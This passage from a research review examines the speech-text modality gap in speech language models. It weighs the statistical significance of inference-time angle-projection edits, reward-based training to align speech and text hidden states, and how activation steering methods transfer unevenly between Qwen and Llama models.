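| Silences trimmed | 139 | 126 | +13 |
| Speech vectors merged | 139 | 154 | −15 |

Each edit changed whether more than a quarter of the 1,000 answers were correct, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. None of the net effects was statistically distinguishable from zero.

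If angle projection also changed the result on 28% of questions, it would change about 155 of the 553 in sd-qa. A net change would then need to reach about 25 questions to be significant at the 5% level. The fully tuned Qwen's gain of 28 would be significant, but the LoRA Llama's gain of 19 and the fully tuned Llama's loss of 20 would not. The difference between the two Llamas is 39 questions, which would just exceed the roughly 35 needed when comparing two models. But this is one of several comparisons that could have stood out, which weakens the evidence.

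The true share of changed answers may be lower. BBH questions have two possible answers, so a small disturbance can turn a wrong answer into a right one. On an open question such as "Who is Sean Hannity?", a disturbance is much less likely to produce the right answer by accident. If fewer answers changed, a smaller net change would be significant. Releasing the answers to each question before and after the edits would settle this without a new experiment.

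### Training speech to resemble text

Training can make speech vectors resemble text vectors while the rest of the model adapts, whereas an inference-time edit leaves the model's weights unchanged. If misalignment between speech and text vectors causes errors, such training should narrow the modality gap. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models* using reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward answers more likely.

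Wang and colleagues rewarded all their models for right answers in the required format, and some also for similar hidden states. They measured this similarity by averaging the hidden states of the tokens in the answer to a spoken question, doing the same for a correct answer to the written question, and taking the cosine between the two averages at every layer. A further reward measured how similar the two answers were in meaning.

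The table shows average accuracy on two sets of multiple-choice questions for an internal version of Phi-4-Multimodal and for Qwen2.5-Omni. All the models reasoned step by step.

| Training | Phi-4, speech | Phi-4, text | Phi-4, gap | Qwen2.5-Omni, speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.06 | 78.50 | 8.44 | 74.50 |
| Right answers | 73.17 | 81.00 | 7.83 | 77.10 |
| Right answers and similar hidden states | 75.83 | 82.22 | 6.39 | 76.45 |
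| Right answers and similar meaning | 78.73 | 83.59 | 4.86 | 77.71 |
| All three | 79.57 | 83.56 | 3.99 | 76.84 |
| Right answers, text questions only | 76.86 | 83.76 | 6.90 | – |

Rewarding similar hidden states for speech and text raised Phi-4's speech score from 92.2% to 95.6% of the original language model's text score. In Qwen2.5-Omni, it lowered the same figure from 99.2% to 98.4%. Wang and colleagues think the reward constrained Qwen2.5-Omni too tightly. That model had already been trained extensively, and forcing its speech states to follow text at every layer may have left it less able to process features specific to speech. Phi-4 had received little such training, so it could still benefit from the guidance.

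A simpler explanation is that Qwen2.5-Omni had almost nothing left to gain. Its loss of 0.65 points is also smaller than the standard error of a single score, about 0.9 points, so the reward may have had no effect on it. Phi-4's gain of 2.66 points is better supported, but it comes from a single training run.

Training Phi-4 on written questions alone improved its speech score more than the hidden-state reward did. A model can therefore get much better at spoken questions by reasoning better in general, without being trained to align speech with text. The hidden-state reward left a slightly smaller gap between speech and text, 6.4 points compared with 6.9.

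Applying the hidden-state reward only to layers 11 to 20 of Phi-4's 32 layers gave 75.48%, nearly as much as applying it to all 32. Applying it only to the first ten or the last two layers was less effective. The middle layers may therefore be a good place to try angle projection, although angle projection edits the tokens of the question and the reward concerned those of the answer.

The full method had few side effects on speech. Phi-4's word error rate in transcription hardly changed (4.16% to 4.20%), so the gains did not come from better recognition. Its score on a test of features such as tone and stress rose from 56.7% to 57.4%. On sd-qa, the set that Xiang and colleagues used for their edits, speech and text accuracy both rose by 2.53 points, so the gap between them did not change.

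Kim and colleagues trained speech vectors to resemble text more directly. They matched the number of speech vectors to the number of text tokens, then penalized low cosine similarity between each speech vector and its text vector at the input and at four layers of Qwen2.5-7B. They also tried penalizing the mean squared distance between the vectors, which depends on length as well as direction. Another penalty they tried, InfoNCE, makes each speech vector more similar to its own text vector than to other text vectors.

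| Penalty | Spoken chat, out of 10 | Spoken reasoning | Speech understanding | Change in instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.24 | 52.00 | 53.14 | −17.68 |
| Cosine | 7.85 | 52.91 | 53.85 | −12.18 |
| Squared distance | 7.66 | 48.46 | 53.63 | −24.51 |
| InfoNCE | 7.48 | 48.75 | 53.67 | −23.30 |

The cosine penalty gave the best result on every test. A squared-distance penalty made reasoning and instruction following worse than no penalty. This agrees with the results of the two edits, where matching direction helped and matching length as well did not. But squared distances are larger for longer vectors, so this penalty may have been too strong compared with the rest of the training.

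Better alignment did not always improve task performance. InfoNCE raised CKA at the input to 0.71, compared with 0.64 for the cosine penalty, but gave lower task scores.

Speech also carries useful information that text lacks. When Kim and colleagues gave their model text in place of speech, its score on spoken reasoning rose from 52.9 to 58.9, but its score on speech understanding fell from 53.9 to 34.4. The speech understanding test includes questions about how someone speaks, which can't be answered from a transcript. Angle projection could remove the same information from a speech vector, and the loss would not show up in sd-qa scores because sd-qa questions depend only on the words.

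### How steering transfers between language models

Edits to hidden states also give uneven results in models that process only text. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Two of the methods are meant to replace the worked examples in a prompt, such as pairs of countries and capitals. One adds a function vector, which is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, to a hidden state. The other takes a hidden state from a prompt with examples, called a task vector, and substitutes it for the hidden state in a prompt without them.

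The table gives the share of model-task pairs in which each method recovered at least a given fraction of the accuracy with five examples.

| Method | At least half | At least 90% | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, usual settings | 47% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 35% | 16% |

The third method, DoLa, compares the predictions of the last layer with those of an earlier one. On TruthfulQA, it helped the first Llama model and Pythia but did little for most of the other eight models. It lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2 72B from 44% to 39%.

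Da Silva and colleagues looked for a cause in model features such as the number of layers and attention heads, the type of attention and the vocabulary size, but found no clear pattern. The different results for Qwen and Llama in the speech experiment are therefore not unusual.

The same edit may help one model and harm another because they need different settings. Better settings improved results, and the best layer and strength varied widely between models and tasks, so an edit that fails in one model might have worked at a different layer or strength. Choosing the layer and the size of the turn for each model, using questions kept separate from the test, instead of always making the full turn, would show whether the fully tuned Llama can benefit at all.

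Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, studied function vectors in one Qwen and one Llama model, with one task for each. They gave the models prompts with scrambled examples and tried to restore the right answer by editing the last token's hidden state. Copying in the state from a correct prompt at a single layer had almost no effect, but doing so at that layer and all later ones produced the right answer on all 64 test prompts. A speech edit might also fail at one layer but work when repeated at later ones, which is another reason to find out which layers Xiang and colleagues edited.

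The function vectors worked at a single layer, but they were 77 times as long as the natural difference between the two prompts' hidden states in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. When scaled down to that length, they also had almost no effect.

Shih and colleagues then replaced each function vector with other vectors of the same length. In the table, a value of 1 equals the effect of copying in the correct states at all the later layers.

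| Vector added | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector for the task | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Other meaningful vectors | 0.61 to 0.67 | At most 0.09 |
| Random vector | 0.18 | At most 0.09 |

Llama responded only to the vector built for its task, while Qwen responded at least as well to vectors built for other purposes. If their speech versions behave the same way, Qwen's gains from angle projection may not depend on turning the speech vectors towards the right word. Turning them towards the text vector of a different word would test this. If the explanation is correct, the gain should remain in Qwen and disappear in the LoRA version of Llama.
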